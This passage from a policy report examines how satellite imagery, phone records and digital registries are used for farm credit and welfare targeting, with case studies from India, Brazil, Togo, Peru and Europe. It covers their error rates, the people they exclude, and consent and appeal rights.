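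To estimate yields, staff harvest and weigh the grain from a small measured square in each of a sample of fields. Statisticians then fit a line that predicts the weights from each field's peak greenness (NDVI). If the line were 6 × NDVI − 1, in tonnes per hectare, a field that peaked at 0.8 would have an estimated yield of 3.8 tonnes per hectare, and one that peaked at 0.7 would have 3.2. The method distinguishes poor fields from average ones better than average ones from excellent ones, because NDVI levels off once leaves cover the ground. It can also overestimate the yield if a heatwave late in the season shrivels the grain while the leaves are still green.

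As in credit scoring, tests can overstate a model's accuracy. Neighbouring pixels in a field look almost the same, so the model scores too well if some are in the training data and others are in the test. A fair test uses whole villages left out of the training data, preferably in a later season, because a late monsoon shifts every field's curve.

### Why small, mixed plots are hard

Sentinel-2's smallest pixels are 10 metres wide. The paprika plots in the Malawi trial were half an acre, the area of a square about 45 metres on each side. That area equals about 20 pixels, but only 9 to 16 pixels would lie wholly inside the square, depending on how it lines up with the pixel grid. The pixels on the edge mix the crop with a path, a tree or the neighbour's field. A strip 15 metres wide may not contain a single whole pixel.

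Farmers who sow beans between rows of maize create the same mixture in the middle of the plot. Clouds hide the ground from satellites during the monsoon, when much of India's crop is growing. NITI Aayog also cites researchers who warn that many farm AI models come from industrialised farming and work less well with mixed cropping, rain-fed land and varied soils.

The Council on Energy, Environment and Water (CEEW), an Indian research institute, reports an accuracy of around 75 percent for its own method of mapping burnt fields from Sentinel-2 images. That method only sorts fields into burnt and unburnt, while a crop map must distinguish many crops. An overall percentage can also mislead. If farmers had burned a tenth of the fields, a map that marked every field as unburnt would be 90 percent accurate but miss all the burnt ones. An auditor should ask for separate error rates for each crop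 and for small and large plots.

IANS's report of the December factsheet gives no error rate for India's crop survey. If 5 percent of entries were wrong, about 18 million of the 369 million plots would be recorded with the wrong crop. If each farmer had three plots and the errors were random, about one farmer in seven (1 − 0.95³, or 14 percent) would have at least one wrong entry.

Such errors do most harm when officials use the record to detect fraud. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 farmers who offer paddy to the state did not grow any. A record that is right 95 percent of the time would flag 19 of them, along with 49 of the 980 honest farmers. Nearly three-quarters of the flagged farmers would be honest, so officials should visit a flagged farmer's fields before refusing payment.

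### Lending on the strength of a crop

A lender can use the crop record to set a loan limit. In China, the online bank MYbank lets farmers mark out their plots on a phone and uses satellite images to judge what they are growing. In India, the ministry says, banks take verified farmer, land and crop details directly from AgriStack and receive loan applications already filled in and scored for risk. It says banks can approve working capital in under 30 minutes, where smallholders once needed several visits over several weeks.

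For a small borrower, a correct label matters more than a precise yield estimate. If a bank lends up to 30 percent of a crop's expected value, a hectare of wheat that should yield 4 tonnes at $250 a tonne supports a loan of $300. A yield estimate that is a quarter too low cuts the limit to $225, while wrongly labeling the field "fallow" cuts it to zero.

The bank saves most on field visits, which are expensive relative to a small loan, while checking one more field from existing images costs very little. The bank can also check in mid-season whether the borrower planted the crop the loan was for, which would have helped the Malawian lender whose riskiest borrowers diverted their seed and fertiliser. But the images don't show what price the farmer will get or what they owe to others. If the plot is rented out and the ID lists only owners, the landlord may get a loan based on the tenant's crop.

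### Satellite checks before farm loans in Brazil

Brazil uses satellites to help decide who can get a rural loan. A December 2024 rule requires banks, before lending under the rural credit system, to check whether native vegetation on the property was cleared after 31 July 2019. They consult a list based on Prodes, the national space research institute's deforestation monitoring programme. If the list shows clearing, the land is ineligible for rural credit unless the owner produces a permit, a plan to restore or regularise the land, or a technical report showing that no clearing took place after the cut-off date, as Bronoski (2026) explains in *Adiamento de nova regra do crédito rural beneficia propriedades desmatadas no MT*.

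The government has postponed the rule twice. It took effect for larger properties on 1 April 2026, but Banco Central do Brasil's *CMN Resolution No. 5,303* (2026) reset the dates six weeks later. The check will now begin on 4 January 2027 for properties above fifteen fiscal modules (a land unit that varies by municipality), on 1 July 2027 for those between four and fifteen, and on 3 January 2028 for smaller ones and for many settlements and traditional communities. Bronoski reports that some farms in Mato Grosso received subsidised credit in the meantime that they might not have qualified for under the original timetable.

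The national farm confederation asked the Supreme Court to suspend the rule. Its complaint, according to Datagro, an agricultural consultancy, is that Prodes data do not separate legal from illegal clearing. Datagro also says that producers reported blocked loans even on legally recognised areas while the April version was in force. The complaint is reasonable up to a point, because satellite images show that trees have gone, but establishing that their removal was illegal requires a permit database that the satellite programme does not have. Brazil deals with this by making the owner prove the clearing was lawful. That is much harder for a family that has to commission a technical report than for a large ranch with a lawyer, which is a good argument for starting with the largest properties.

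Between 2019 and 2025, about 15 percent of public rural credit, or R$92.4 billion, went to properties with alerts for deforestation or degraded vegetation, according to figures from the mapping network MapBiomas in Cardoso (2026), *Crédito rural financiou R$ 92,4 bi em áreas com alertas ambientais*. Supporters of the rule can cite this figure, but it is an upper limit on the credit that a perfect check would have stopped, because an alert does not prove a crime. Brazil's development bank, BNDES, already screens for such alerts and has refused R$1.1 billion of credit, according to Jornal de Brasília, *BNDES veta R$ 1,1 bi em crédito para donos de terras* (2026).

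### Plot coordinates for the European market

The European Union's deforestation regulation applies similar reasoning to trade in seven commodities, including coffee, cocoa, soy and palm oil. It bars products grown on land deforested after 2020, and importers must be able to show where their goods came from. The rules apply to large and medium-sized firms from 30 December 2026 and to most micro and small ones from 30 June 2027, according to *EU deforestation deadline puts coffee traceability to the test* (Mercer, 2026).

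The European firm has the legal duty, but it needs data from the farm to comply. Mercer points out that a small producer abroad may in effect face the earlier deadline when a large European buyer asks for records. A buyer choosing between two growers has reason to prefer the one with plot coordinates, so a farmer whose plot is not mapped could lose a customer even without having cut down any trees.

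The regulation's 2023 text requires at least one latitude and longitude point for each plot, to six decimal places, and a full outline for plots above four hectares other than cattle land. Six decimal places correspond to about 11 centimetres at the equator, but an ordinary phone is often wrong by several metres, so a point taken near the edge of a half-acre coffee plot beside a forest can fall among the trees. Whoever collects the coordinates should stand in the middle of the plot or, better, walk around it. Mongabay's *Who's implementing EUDR?* (2026) follows soy traders in Brazil, cocoa companies in Ghana and palm oil farmers in Southeast Asia as they adapt to the rules after several delays.

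### Crop fires in Punjab that the satellites missed

Nearly a million farmers in the Indian state of Punjab grow rice and then wheat, with about 25 days in between to clear the rice stubble. *Punjab's Stubble-Burning Crisis Persists As Alternatives Are Costly For Small Farmers* (Bukhari, 2026) describes one farmer who pays labourers about 7,000 rupees ($70) each to clear it. Many who can't afford that burn the stubble, and the smoke drifts towards Delhi. The authorities fine farmers for burning and subsidise machines that make it unnecessary.

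Officials count farm fires with heat sensors on satellites that pass over between about 10:30 am and 1:30 pm. By that count, fires in Punjab and neighbouring Haryana fell by around 90 percent between 2022 and 2025. The environmental organisation iFOREST examined images from a weather satellite that covers the region every 15 minutes, and found that over 90 percent of Punjab's large fires in 2024 and 2025 started after 3 pm, compared with 3 percent in 2021, according to The Wire's *Govt data on farm fires does not paint entire picture*.

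That shift alone could account for the officially reported drop in fires. If 97 of every 100 fires burned before 3 pm in 2021 and fewer than 10 did in 2025, a daytime count would fall by about 90 percent even if farmers burned as many fields. This estimate is rough because iFOREST's shares refer to large fires and the official comparison starts a year later. Burning did decline, since the area of burnt land, which does not depend on the time of day fires burn, fell by a little over a third, from 31,447 square kilometres in 2022 to about 20,000 in 2025.

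Other researchers found the same change. *Timing the Flames* (Jethva, 2026) used a South Korean satellite to show that burning had moved towards late afternoon since 2022. NASA's *New timing for stubble burning in India* cites a study by Indian space agency researchers that found the peak moved from about 1:30 pm in 2020 to about 5 pm in 2024. CEEW compared the standard sensors with high-resolution commercial images of 74 square kilometres of Punjab over two days and found that the sensors had detected 7 of 169 fires.

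The newspaper Jagran (2026) reports that farmers have worked out when the satellites pass and time their fires to come before or after. This is probably true of many farmers, though the images show only when they burn, not why. In Haryana, most large fires already came after 3 pm in 2019, so habit may explain some of the pattern.

Farmers can easily change the hour of a fire, just as people could change their number of texts in the Nairobi experiment. A burn scar is harder to hide, but Sentinel-2 passes only every five days, and a farmer in a hurry to sow wheat may plough the scar under before it does. Weather satellites that take pictures every 10 or 15 minutes catch the evening fires, but their pixels are too coarse to identify a farm. Each pixel from the South Korean satellite is about 4 kilometres wide and covers some 1,600 hectares. A state that wants to fine individuals therefore still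 needs drones or people on the ground.

An undercount of fires can lead officials to monitor less, and so to miss more fires. Punjabi Jagran (2026) reported in October that officials had been told to deploy 125 drones in Punjab in 2026 but used only 66 because fewer fires had been recorded. By mid-November, satellites had produced 5,835 alerts in the state that season, according to Parminder K (2026). Any agency that ties penalties to a monitoring system should regularly check it against a different instrument, ideally one whose timetable farmers don't know.

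### Whether monitored farmers get more or cheaper credit

The evidence for these schemes includes no trial comparing monitored farmers' loans with those of similar unmonitored farmers. The ministry's 30-minute claim is about speed. Faster approval saves a farmer several trips to the bank, but it does not mean that the bank lends to more people. Interest rates on most Kisan Credit Card loans are also unlikely to fall, because the government already sets them. The closest relevant experiment, the fingerprinting trial in Malawi, did not widen access to loans.

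Researchers could study the effects of these checks by using the fact that governments introduced them in stages. India's crop survey grew from 492 districts to 676 in two years. Comparing farm lending in districts that joined early and late would resemble the study of Genesis's branches in Guatemala, provided that lending in the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. Brazil's timetable allows a sharper comparison, because from January to June 2027 owners with slightly more than fifteen fiscal modules face the satellite check and owners with slightly fewer do not. Researchers would have to make sure that owners had not split their farms to stay under the threshold.

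A bank could answer the question more directly by asking applicants for permission to use their crop records, then showing loan officers the records of a randomly chosen half. It could compare the two groups by the share approved, the size and price of the loans, and repayment after the harvest. The bank should include tenants, with crops checked on the plots they rent, because a crop record could replace the land title they don't have.

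## Find the people the records leave out or get wrong

A lender that tests its credit score on its own customers learns nothing about people who never applied. A ministry that checks its farmer registry for mistakes finds only mistakes about farmers who are in it. Someone has to look for the people the records miss, because they seldom complain. Many don't know that a record is the reason an office turned them away.

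### Two error rates

Suppose a programme covers 1,000 people, 200 of them poor. It has money for 200 people and uses a score to pick them, and 120 of those it picks are poor.

| | Selected | Not selected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Not poor | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Exclusion error is the share of people who should qualify but whom the programme leaves out, here 80 out of 200, or 40 percent. Inclusion error is the share of selected people who should not qualify, also 80 out of 200. The two rates match only because the number of people selected equals the number of poor people. With money for 300 people, the programme might reach 150 of the 200 poor people, which would cut exclusion error to 25 percent and raise inclusion error to 50 percent.

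Some agencies divide the 80 mistaken payments by all 800 people who are not poor and report an inclusion error of 10 percent. The programme classifies 84 percent of people correctly, but this overall accuracy is as misleading as it was for the maps of burnt fields. An auditor should ask for the four counts in the table and calculate the rates independently.

The rates also depend on who is among the 1,000. If the list came from a phone company, and another 100 poor people in the area have no phone, the programme misses 180 of 300 poor people. Its exclusion error is 60 percent, and nobody could discover this from the phone company's data alone.

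### Togo: finding poor people through their phone records

When Togo went into lockdown in 2020, its government had no register of poor households, and its last census was nine years old and did not cover wealth. In April the government launched Novissi, which paid people about $10 every two weeks by mobile money. The first payments went to people around the capital whom the voter register listed with an informal occupation. For a later rural phase, the government wanted to reach the poorest people in the 100 poorest of its 397 cantons, the smallest administrative units.

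Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* how they helped choose whom to pay. They identified the poorest cantons from published wealth estimates based on satellite images. They interviewed 8,915 phone subscribers there for about 40 minutes each and trained a model to predict a person's poverty from call records. They used the model to score the other subscribers, and the programme paid those rated poorest among the people who registered. The programme had money for 29 percent of the people in the area.

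The researchers compared this with other ways of choosing. The table gives the exclusion error of each, meaning the share of the poorest 29 percent it would miss.

| How the programme chooses | Rural programme | Simulated national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Informal occupation (the first rule) | 78% | 76% |
| Lottery | 70% | 71% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
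| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| List of possessions | 70% | 46% |
| Ten-question scorecard | No data | 40% |
| Proxy means test | No data | 37% |

The last three methods need a register that covers every household. A proxy means test is a formula that estimates a household's spending from facts such as its possessions and housing. The list of possessions did no better than a lottery in the rural areas, where the phone survey asked about only ten items, three of which dominated the result.

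Aiken and colleagues report exclusion errors 4 to 21 percent lower than under the geographic rules and 9 to 35 percent higher than with a full register. These are relative changes, so the 21 percent cut is a fall from 67 to 53 percent in rural areas, and the 4 percent cut is a fall from 52 to 50 percent nationwide. Togo had no full register, so the register's advantage is hypothetical, and the figure for the proxy means test assumes a formula with fully up-to-date weights.

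The rural figures also have a weakness. The researchers could not measure spending over the phone, so they judged the model against a proxy means test, which captures only about 48 percent of the variation in spending. The phone model still beat every alternative that Togo could have used in those cantons that year, and it took months rather than years to set up. This is a good reason to use phone records in an emergency, but neither Aiken and colleagues nor *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of such methods, proposes them as a replacement for surveys.

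### Most of the missing people never reached the model

Besides the model's errors, there were problems with registration and missing phone data. About 40 percent of registered voters in the eligible areas tried to sign up, and 72 percent of those succeeded, after four attempts on average. About 27 percent of registrations came from SIM cards with no recent phone history to score.

Of 1,000 poor voters, about 400 would try, 288 would finish and 210 would have a score. The model would pick 47 percent of those with a score, or about 99 people. This estimate is rough because it treats the steps as independent. Replacing the phone model with the best method in the table would raise the number picked to only about 132. Getting twice as many people to try would raise it to about 198, provided the programme had money to pay them. Radio advertisements and help with the sign-up menu may therefore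 be a better investment than a better algorithm.

Women are the clearest case of people the records leave out. In rural Togo, 33 percent of women owned a phone, compared with 71 percent of men. Aiken and colleagues checked the model for bias and found that it was no more likely to wrongly exclude poor women than poor men. But the check covered only households whose phone numbers they could match to call records, about two-thirds of the national survey, so the model could pass it even if most rural women could not join the programme.

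### How fast a poverty model goes out of date

Poverty scores become less accurate as they age, just as credit scores do. When the Togo researchers used a model or phone data about 18 months old, precision (the share of selected people who are poor) fell by 10 to 14 percent. That loss was nearly as large as the phone method's gain over choosing people by area.

In *Moving Targets*, Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock (2023) measured the same decay in proxy means tests, using surveys from six countries. Accuracy fell by roughly 1.5 to 1.9 percentage points a year. Governments typically update these tests every five to eight years, so a six-year-old test would have lost around 10 points. Part of the loss comes from an outdated formula, because possessions that once marked a household as comfortable become common, and the rest comes from outdated data, because families become poorer or richer after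 the interview.

Phone records make it easy to update old data, since adding a new month of calls costs almost nothing, but updating an old formula takes new interviews. The Togo team did its interviews in two weeks, so a programme could repeat them every year.

Another option is to ask neighbours to rank households by need. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) discusses evidence from Burkina Faso that such rankings predicted later poverty better than a survey formula did, apparently because neighbours considered the right things. The rankings also became less accurate.

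A more powerful algorithm is unlikely to make up for missing information. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) compares linear regression with XGBoost, the method behind the Mexican credit score, on household data from nine African countries. XGBoost explained more of the variation between households than the regression did in four countries and less in five, and the regression ranked households slightly better in all nine. Both methods explained about half of the variation in Burkina Faso and less than 14 percent in Ethiopia.

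### Farmers whom the land records omit

A prediction can miss a poor person by chance, but people are missing from a register for reasons that recur, so every scheme that relies on it leaves out the same groups.

Four brothers in a remote village in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, farm forest land under a title that lists all four of them. They are Adivasis, or indigenous people, and hold the title under a 2006 law that recognises forest rights. When officials digitised the land records, they entered only one brother's name, according to The India Forum's *When Adivasi Farmers Come Face to Face with AgriStack* (2026). The other three still farm their portions but have no plot to claim in AgriStack, and its name-matching software cannot detect that their names are missing.

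Chakradhar Buddha, who co-wrote that article and co-founded the research group LibTech, says around 48 percent of the state's forest-title holders have no farmer registration, according to The News Minute's *Adivasi farmers fear dependence on digitisation will affect access*. LibTech works on behalf of these farmers, so a sceptic may want a second source. The state could check the figure by matching its list of forest titles against the registry and publishing how many are missing.

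The problem is older than AgriStack. LibTech (2024) describes Marri Sundara Rao, a forest title holder who never received a payment from an earlier state scheme for farmers. In Madhya Pradesh, Adivasi farmers whose land had disappeared from the online records protested for nine days in June 2026. *In MP village, Adivasi farmers’ land goes missing from digital records* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that their only proof was fraying booklets and old documents.

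Tenants are missing from the registry because of a policy choice. The software can enrol them, but the central government lets each state decide whether to do so, according to an answer in the Parliament of India. Andhra Pradesh has a separate card for tenants, but since 2019 a tenant has needed the landowner's approval to get one. The News Minute reports that some owners refuse to sign because they fear losing the land. Under an earlier law from 2011, village assemblies had more power to identify who was farming. Justinian's tenants had a similar difficulty because the person with the most to lose from an accurate record controlled it.

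Labourers who work other people's fields have no claim under either system, though they outnumber farmers in 52 percent of India's districts, according to Down To Earth's *AgriStack*.

These gaps matter more as the ID becomes compulsory. Fourteen states now require it for PM-KISAN, the central government's cash payment to farmers. The News Minute also reports that Chhattisgarh has barred farmers from selling paddy to the state without the ID. The check that keeps traders out of the paddy scheme would also exclude a grower whose name is missing from the title.

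### Madhya Pradesh: registered but still waiting

Being in the records does not guarantee service. In April 2026 Madhya Pradesh replaced its usual way of selling subsidised fertiliser with e-VIKAS, an online portal that requires farmers to register. Shagun visited a village computer centre there in October, where farmers came day after day to book a token. The centre opened at 9:55 am, and the first booking succeeded almost an hour later.

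Ram Bharose Damle, who is 70 and farms one acre, had spent about two hours there on each of five days. He said the portal worked for perhaps half an hour a day and that the one-time passwords sent to his phone often failed. On the fifth day the portal offered him one 50-kilogram bag, worth 1,350 rupees (about $14), at a depot 35 to 40 kilometres away.

The portal's own statistics would probably not count Damle as excluded, since he eventually got through. Farmers who gave up on the third day would appear only as a drop in the number of tokens, which could look like lower demand. Anyone running such a portal should therefore record failed attempts and abandoned bookings, and compare each village's sales with the previous year's.

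### Jharkhand: removing "ghosts" from the ration lists

Governments often add identity checks to stop fraud, and these checks lower inclusion error. Jharkhand, in eastern India, is the best-studied case. Between 2016 and 2018 the state cancelled ration cards, which entitle poor households to subsidised grain, on the grounds that the holders did not exist. It also began to require fingerprint checks at ration shops.

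*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) found that corruption fell, but 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point during the reforms. The researchers also surveyed households whose cards the state had deleted, and close to 88 percent of the cards belonged to genuine households, according to The Wire.

In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, published by Ideas for India, the economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors object that summaries of the study give the false impression that there is experimental evidence that the fingerprint checks reduced theft. They are right about the experiment, which randomised only the fingerprint requirement. That requirement did not reduce theft by itself, and it cut benefits by about a tenth for the 23 percent of beneficiaries who had not already linked an ID. Theft fell later,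 when the state began to use the transaction records to decide how much grain to send to the shops. The evidence that this change reduced theft is the timing of the fall, which is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison.

The fingerprint requirement burdened recipients immediately, but it saved money only when officials used the data against the shopkeepers. It would have been better to link everyone's ID first and require fingerprints only once almost no households remained unlinked.

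### Telangana: an algorithm that found cars

Telangana, also in southern India, combines records from many government databases in a system called Samagra Vedika and uses it to decide who qualifies for welfare. When the system links an asset to the wrong person, that person loses the benefit. Amnesty International (2024) cites reports that it wrongly listed people as car owners. An Al Jazeera investigation, carried by the Pulitzer Center, describes one of them, Maher Bee, whose family was refused subsidised grain.

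Telangana cancelled 1.9 million ration cards. The News Minute reports that the state had applied 17 criteria by computer. Petitioners in a public-interest case complained that the state had given the cardholders no hearing, and in April 2022 the Supreme Court of India (2022) ordered it to verify the cancelled cards in the field.

Jayesh Ranjan, the official in charge of the state's information technology, defends the system. He told Al Jazeera that in-person checks had depended on the discretion of officials, who misused it. This is a serious argument, since a family that has to bribe an inspector is excluded too. He also told South First, in *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards*, that the algorithm now filters out up to 95 percent of spurious applications, up from 84 percent. That figure covers only inclusion error, the acceptance of ineligible applicants, so a system that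 rejected every application would score 100 percent.

The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead* says that Telangana wrongly denied food to more than 15,000 people. One of them, Bismillah Bee, has waited over seven years for her rations. Officials eventually accepted that the system was wrong about her, then gave a different reason for refusing. The 15,000 may include only the errors that have come to light. It is a small number next to the 1.9 million cancelled cards, but researchers who drew their own sample in Jharkhand found that most cancellations there were wrong.

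Indian states have deleted 24.9 million ration cards since 2020, according to Outlook India's *Government Deleted 2.49 Crore Ration Cards In Five Years*. Some of the holders had died, moved or never existed, but nobody can say what share were real people still living at the same address without visiting a random sample.

### Officials in Peru who bend the rules

Central systems depend on local staff to collect data on households. Peru's national office designs the forms and runs the algorithm that classifies households by poverty, while municipal officials visit homes and fill in the forms. Cerna-Aragon and García (2025) found in *Making the eyes of the state* that these officials were short of resources and had to work around the rules to make the system fit local conditions.

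*Focalización de los hogares para programas sociales* (García, Cerna and Puémape, 2018), an earlier article by the same researchers and a colleague, describes how this worked in two districts, whose names it changes. Tumihuasi is rural, with fewer than 1,500 people and a poverty rate above 60 percent. The algorithm classified nearly everybody there as poor or extremely poor, so officials skipped steps that required long journeys over difficult terrain. This let them meet the ministry's deadlines and put through applications that the full procedure would have delayed.

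Aquino is a city district of more than 100,000 people with a wide range of incomes. Its officials could not predict the algorithm's result and had to visit every home. They did not know how the algorithm weighed the answers, so they made up theories to explain refusals to applicants. They also had no way to act when they met people they considered needy but whom the algorithm had not classified that way, such as teenage mothers and women whose former partners paid no child support.

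In Tumihuasi, local officials' discretion corrected one kind of error. They knew something that made most of the form unnecessary, and their shortcut got people into the records. The study is small and did not measure how many of the households were poor, so some better-off families may have got in too. In Aquino, the officials' knowledge went unused, and the researchers recommend that the ministry collect it when revising the algorithm.

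Kenya's experience shows the limits of letting local people choose who gets help. When the country set out to give poor households free health cover, its national targeting tool was not ready, so counties filled their quotas with help from chiefs, village elders and health volunteers. *Poverty is a social issue, not a mathematical problem* reports that the criteria varied substantially from county to county, so a family's chances depended partly on where it lived.

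A sensible compromise is to let local officials add people but not remove them. Officials would record the reason for each addition, and the central office would visit a random sample of the people added. This leaves less room for the corruption that Ranjan describes, because officials who cannot remove anyone have less to threaten people with. They could still sell additions, which the visits are meant to catch.

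### Search for missing people

An audit that starts from the register cannot find people who are not in it. Auditors should pick some villages at random, walk the fields during the season, ask who farms each plot and then look those people up in the register. If they check 400 farmers and a fifth are missing, their estimate of the missing share would be accurate to within about 4 percentage points, or nearer 6 if the missing farmers tend to be concentrated in certain villages. They should also record who owns the land, who farms it and whether that person is a woman, since an overall figure can hide a group that is almost entirely absent.

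Refusals and deletions need an audit too. Staff can visit a random sample of the households struck off. If they find no genuine households in 300 visits, the true share of genuine households among those struck off is very probably below 1 percent. If the share is anything like Jharkhand's, they will find some in the first ten visits. The agency should make these visits before it cancels anything, which would have spared Telangana's cardholders years without their cards before the court's order.

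Counting successful appeals is a poor substitute for finding everyone who was wrongly refused. Suppose an office wrongly refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them appeal and 45 win. The office can report that it corrected 45 mistakes, while 955 people remain wrongly refused. Venky Ramachandran (2026), writing in the magazine Down To Earth, proposes that AgriStack publish its unresolved errors, reversals on appeal and resolution times next to its enrolment figures. This would cost little and be more useful than announcing only the number of IDs.

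### Serve people whose record fails

Ramachandran's most useful proposal is a non-denial rule, which gives eligible farmers another way to get the benefit when registration, authentication or correction fails. If a record was unresolved, the office would check the case before refusing it. Damle could have received a paper token for one bag of fertiliser after a day of failed passwords. Fraudsters will try the fallback too, but losing a $14 bag is minor compared with a missed sowing, so the office should hand over the benefit first and visit a random tenth of these cases afterwards.

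He also wants AgriStack to record separately who a person is, what rights they have in the land, who is farming it this season and who qualifies for a given benefit. The four brothers' problem arises because the system combines these. It can identify each brother, and all four farm, but it uses the single name in the ownership field to decide everything else.

Some repairs are under way. Holders of forest titles in Palghar, a district of Maharashtra, can now get farmer IDs and ask for changes to their land details, according to Free Press Journal's *Palghar FRA beneficiaries can now register for AgriStack Farmer IDs*. Madhya Pradesh began sending teams to farmers' homes in August, according to IANS's *CM Yadav urges MP farmers to register digital IDs* (2026). Home visits help people who cannot reach a computer centre or use the website, but someone whose land is recorded as a brother's also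 needs the team to be able to start a correction. Ramachandran would make the state responsible for corrections. The official who receives a complaint would open a tracked case with the other departments, so the farmer would not have to go from office to office.

### Give reasons, and let a person overrule the system

A refusal letter should identify the record behind the decision. "You are not eligible" leaves Maher Bee with nothing to dispute, but a letter saying that the transport department lists a particular car in her name would let her ask for the registration papers. If a prediction caused the refusal, the letter should name the few facts that counted most. International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) makes the same case for loan applicants, whose alternative data may contain errors that no credit bureau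 has checked.

Human review helps only if the reviewer can see evidence from outside the system and has the authority to overrule it. Bismillah Bee's human review went against her even after officials accepted the error. An agency can test its reviewers by comparing how often they overturn refusals with how often field visits show that refusals were wrong. If visits find errors in 20 percent of refusals and reviewers overturn 1 percent, the review leaves most of the errors uncorrected.

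### What European law requires

European Union law goes further than most in giving people a right to contest automated scores. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. When the law allows such a decision on the basis of a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome.

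In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The case was about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. Credit-scoring companies used to argue that they only sold scores and that lenders made the decisions. Under that argument, an applicant could be left without an explanation, because the scorer would not count as making a decision and the lender could not explain the score.

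In February 2025 the court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must submit the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's.

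Such explanations also make a score easier to game, as the Nairobi experiment showed, but that is a weak reason to withhold them from applicants.

The EU's AI Act will add duties for the companies that build and use these systems. It treats AI as high-risk when it is used to score individuals' credit or when public authorities use it to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits, so a European version of Samagra Vedika would be high-risk. Providers will have to manage risks, check the quality of their training data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. People affected will be able to ask whoever used the system what part it played in the decision. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to start them on 2 December 2027. The delay does not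 affect the two court rulings, which rest on the data protection regulation.

Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 gives people a right similar to the one in Article 22. India's act of 2023 lets people correct their data but gives them no specific right to contest an automated decision. An Indian farmer or cardholder has to rely on the older principle that the state must hear people before it takes something away from them, as the petitioners against Telangana did.

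## Ask for consent and judge whether it means anything

Consent lets people decide whether anyone may use a record at all, while a right to contest a decision helps them after the record has harmed them. Lenders and ministries usually collect some form of consent, such as a ticked box or a one-time password, so you can learn little from the fact that someone agreed.

Consent is meaningful if the person understands the request, is free to refuse it and would be protected by refusing. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold. A farmer may understand an ID form but sign it because he can't sell his paddy without the ID. A borrower may be free to withhold her bank statements, but lenders may treat anyone who does as a bad risk.

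### How a request works in India's account aggregator system

Since September 2021, India's account aggregator system has transferred customers' financial records, with their approval, from the institutions that hold them to others that request them. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), it is the most developed example anywhere of controlling who may fetch data rather than who may store it.

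An aggregator is a company licensed only to pass on people's financial records with their consent. Suppose a shopkeeper applies for a loan and the lender wants her bank statements. The lender sends a request to an aggregator she has registered with, which shows it to her. If she approves, the aggregator creates a consent artefact, a signed file that computers can read. The Reserve Bank of India (2025) requires the file to state who she is, what information the lender wants and why, who will receive it, and when the consent starts and ends. Her bank checks the file and sends the statements, which the aggregator passes on without keeping a copy.

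Sahamati, the industry's self-regulatory body, publishes sample files. The table compares the loan application file in its *Consent Artefact* with the file in its *Consent artefact periodic consent for monitoring of loan account*.

| Term | Loan application | Monitoring an existing loan |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To process the application | To help collect the loan if payments are overdue |
| Consent lasts | 20 days | 2 years |
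| Records covered | Previous six months | The two years of the consent |
| How often the lender may fetch them | Once | Five times a month |
| How long the lender may keep them | 15 days | 1 month |

One approval of the monitoring request would let a lender view the borrower's account about 120 times. The request's stated purpose mentions overdue payments, but the borrower's bank cannot tell from the file whether a payment is overdue.

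Computers can enforce only some of these terms. The bank can reject a request that arrives after the expiry date or a sixth request in one month. It can't see whether the lender deletes the statements on time or uses them for something else. The Reserve Bank forbids any use that the consent does not specify, but enforcing that rule depends on someone catching the lender. The customer can revoke all or part of her consent, which stops further fetches but doesn't affect the statements the lender already has.

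By 30 October 2026, the system had handled 620 million consents and more than 7 billion data transfers, and 1,212 institutions could request records, according to IANS's *New fee-sharing, reconciliation rules kick in for India's Account Aggregator network* (2026). Lenders used it for 36.8 million loans in the financial year to March 2026, or 11.8 percent of retail and small-business loans by number and 8.4 percent by value, according to Sahamati's *Account Aggregator Crosses 500 Million Consents* (2026). At the institutions Sahamati analysed, borrowers with no earlier credit took 18.2 percent of those loans and women took 19.8 percent.

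Sahamati's June newsletter, *Varta* (2026), reports that institutions had raised 1,972 million consent requests by then and customers had completed 493 million, or one in four. The rest include requests that customers refused, requests they abandoned and requests that failed for technical reasons, but Sahamati does not separate them. It should, because the number of people who read a request and refused it is the best single sign that refusal is possible.

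The newsletter also reports about 295 million data transfers a month but only 19 million new consents. One consent can cover several accounts, so the ratio is not exact, but most transfers probably rely on approvals that customers gave weeks or months earlier and may have forgotten.

### What people understand when they agree

CGAP, a financial-inclusion research group housed at the World Bank, and Sahamati surveyed 1,860 Indian smartphone users in late 2024. CGAP's *Convenience Drives Rapid Adoption of Account Aggregators in India* reports that among people who had not used an aggregator for a loan, 30 percent had heard of the service, up from 12 percent a year earlier. The gap in awareness between men and women grew from 3 percentage points to 10. Among people without upper secondary education, 18 percent had heard of it.

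Of those who had used it for a loan, 85 percent called the experience good or very good. That rating measures whether the screens worked smoothly, and someone can be happy with a two-minute process without knowing that the lender may keep accessing her account for two years.

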